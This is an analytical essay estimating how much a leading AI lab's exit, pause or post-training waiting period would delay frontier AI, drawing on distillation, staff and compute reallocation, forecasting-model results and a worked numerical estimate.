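Measuring a leading lab's lead over its followers doesn't account for what they learn from it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, describes several ways this happens. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Labs hire one another's researchers. They also use *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has documented campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

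A leader can help its rivals by showing that an approach works, even if it doesn't reveal its method. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it worked. Researchers had long speculated that this approach would work. Once OpenAI had shown that it did, Arbel and Tokson write, competitors shifted their efforts to it, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Without o1 to follow, DeepSeek could have taken much longer than four months to commit to the approach, but how long is unknown.

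Followers help leaders too. Meta reportedly set up engineering war rooms to work out DeepSeek's techniques after R1 appeared.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Anthropic's own paper supports this reasoning, since it attributes the small gap between American and Chinese AI to Chinese talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation of American models. If that is right, some of the Chinese progress that American labs cite as a reason to continue depends on the American labs' own work.

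The effect would be small if only one lab withdrew, because a Chinese company that could no longer distil Claude could distil ChatGPT or Gemini instead. The loss of copied knowledge would become large only when the last of the leading labs had withdrawn.

Arbel and Tokson also mention technologies that rivals have failed to copy for decades, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. These depend on factories and on skills that nobody has fully written down. Frontier AI combines methods that spread in months with data centres that rivals cannot copy as quickly.

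### Whether a few people made the key advances

Some people think that measured leads badly understate what a lab contributes, because the breakthroughs came from a few researchers whose approach was unpopular until it worked. They usually cite Alec Radford, lead author of OpenAI's June 2018 paper on its first GPT model. They argue that if Radford and a few colleagues had retired that year, the rest of the field would have continued with other approaches for an unknown length of time.

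The counterargument is that others were close to the same idea. Google had already published the transformer. In February 2018, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had shown that first training a model on ordinary text could improve results on many language tasks, and that October Google released BERT, a transformer trained in a similar way. On this evidence, losing Radford might have delayed the field by a few months.

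OpenAI's absence might have caused a longer delay after GPT-2, when the company bet that a much larger model of the same kind would gain new abilities. GPT-3, released in May 2020, was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. Other companies took about a year to announce language models as large, even though GPT-3 had shown that the expense was worthwhile, and they would presumably have taken longer without it. So OpenAI's key people seem to have mattered more for their willingness to spend money on an unproven idea than for having the idea.

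In 2026 every frontier lab believes in large models and in training them to reason, and several can pay for both. If one lab left, the field would lose fewer unusual convictions than if OpenAI had left in 2018. The exception would be a lab that alone pursues something its rivals consider a waste of money. Its exit could cause a long delay that nobody could have predicted from leaderboards. The same reasoning applies in science, where the most replaceable discoveries are the ones whose importance everyone can see.

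### Where the chips, staff and customers would go

When an AI lab stops, other labs can use its computing power. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, and Google trains its own models on the same kind of chip it rents to Anthropic, so it could soon use Anthropic's share for Gemini. The remaining labs would want these chips because new ones take so long to install. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it.

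Staff can move even faster. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered jobs to all of them. The board reinstated him within days. If it had closed the company instead, Microsoft might have been using most of OpenAI's knowledge by the new year. People who leave a lab can also start another, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.

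Customers would move to the remaining labs, and their payments would help finance those labs' next models. The Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude in its classified systems, but most businesses could probably switch faster, because they don't require the same security reviews and many already use more than one company's models.

A lab that pauses can therefore delay AI by more than a lab that closes. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues for a pause in which the company stops training more capable models, moves its researchers to safety and product work instead of dismissing them, and resumes if its example does not lead others to pause. During the pause, the company keeps its chips and staff, so rivals don't get them. An oil company likewise holds back more oil by shutting its wells than by selling them. The plan to resume limits the delay, though,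 because a company that resumes after six months has given up only six months of its own progress.

How rivals would change their spending is harder to predict. Anthropic describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which competition pushes other companies to adopt its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy also pushes them to race towards superintelligence. If so, they might spend less once Anthropic had gone, but they might equally spend more to win its customers.

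Investors could react more strongly than either. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that progress now depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring on a long slump in AI. The post, written under a pseudonym, warns against a general pause rather than one company's exit. Such an exit might frighten investors if the company's leaders said the technology was too dangerous to build, but it might also please them by removing a competitor.

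### What the models of pauses measure

Amodei's announcements in November 2026 led forecasters to calculate how much a pause would delay AI. Anthropic had promised to delay its next training run by six weeks. It had also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it for research on better models. Amodei wanted a law setting this wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

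In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects. The model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025) and since updated, forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones, with progress speeding up as AI takes over more of the research. The milestones in Lifland's analysis include a Superhuman AI Researcher, which fully automates AI research, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can do nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to calculate the delay to superintelligence.

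| Measure | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | | | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | |

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in training would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this. The figure is small mainly because Anthropic's own research continues. Its staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods during the six weeks, and the postponed training run then benefits from what they have learned. The estimate therefore does not mean that rivals would make up the other 94% of the six weeks, and it would be a very poor guide to what would happen if Anthropic shut down.

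A waiting period has more effect because it recurs with each new model. Häggström (2026) supposes, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half of that because during each wait researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

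The table's figures for waiting periods are probably too high for the rules Amodei described. Lifland generously assumed that the 60–90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, but Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities.

The delay also depends on which labs wait. Amodei's law would bind every frontier company in the United States, but only Anthropic has promised the 14 days. The example run that Lifland links to has a "Leading lab" in the United States and a Chinese lab among its settings, so the figures are best read as delays to the leading lab, or to American labs that all wait together, and not as the delay when Anthropic waits and OpenAI does not. Suppose Anthropic is three weeks ahead and its waiting periods delay it by four weeks. OpenAI then arrives first, and AI is delayed by three weeks instead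 of four. A company that waits alone can delay AI by no more than its lead, apart from any further delay to rivals that would have copied its work.

Gould and Bostock's results agree well with Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation, since both come from the same model. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) shows how much the model depends on one assumption. If AI improves much more slowly at judging which research results will be valuable in practice, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. This 20-month difference is several times larger than any delay in the table. The AI Futures Project notes that limits on using new models for research have less effect if automated research speeds up progress less. IFP, a Washington think tank, considers the size of that speed-up poorly understood.

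### A worked estimate

None of these models covers a lab's exit, but the same kind of calculation can. The assumptions below are guesses informed by the evidence above, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

- With every lab in the race, the leader builds AI that can replace its own research staff in month 12. The second lab does so in month 14, the third in month 15, and the best lab outside these three in month 20.
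- The second lab owes one month of its progress to the leader. The leader owes half a month to each of the other two. The outside lab owes six months to the three together, and loses them only if all three leave.
- The three leading labs have equal resources, and each has twice as much as each of three outside labs. If one leading lab leaves, the other two share whatever moves. If all three leave, the outside labs share it. The resources become useful after three months.
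- Four times the resources double the pace of research, as in Gan's model of AI labs.

Suppose the leader leaves and half of its resources move to rivals. Without the leader's ideas, the second lab would finish in month 15. In month 3 it has 12 months of work left at its old pace, but from then on it has 1.25 times its old resources. Its pace is multiplied by the square root of 1.25, a rise of about 12%, so the remaining work takes 10.7 months. The lab finishes in month 13.7, a delay of 1.7 months. The table gives the other cases.

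| Who leaves | No resources move | Half move | All move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 3 months later | 1.7 months later | 0.8 months later |
| One follower | 0.5 months later | 0.5 months earlier | 1.2 months earlier |
| All three | 14 months later | 7.3 months later | 4.3 months later |

If no resources move elsewhere, the exit of all three labs together delays AI by 14 months, while the delays from each lab exiting alone add up to 4 months. The joint delay is longer because when only one lab exits, the other two replace it.

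A follower's exit could even bring the capability forward, because its chips and staff would go to the lab that was going to finish first. This assumes the order in which the labs would finish is fixed. If success is largely a matter of luck, three separate attempts are better than two larger ones. Under the same square-root rule, if two labs absorbed everything from the third, their combined chance of success would be about 18% lower than that of the original three, so the exit would still cause a delay.

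Nobody knows for certain which lab is the leader. If a lab with an even chance of being the leader or a follower exited, it would delay AI by an average of about 1.75 months, assuming none of its resources moved elsewhere. If half of them moved, the average delay would be under three weeks.

Other assumptions matter as much. If the remaining labs felt less pressure and worked 10% more slowly after the leader left, the delay with no resources moving would rise from 3 to 4.7 months. In the joint case, departing staff might take the leaders' methods to the outside labs. If that saved all six months the outside lab would otherwise lose, the delay with half the resources moving would fall from 7.3 to 3 months.

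Some advocates of stopping think that the exit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would delay AI by five to ten years. For this calculation to give even a five-year delay with no resources moving, the best outside lab would have to finish in month 72 instead of month 20. Losing the three labs it follows would have to slow it by more than four years. That is conceivable if the outside labs can only imitate, but they already have the published methods and the example of what works, and several years of cheaper chips would help them catch up.
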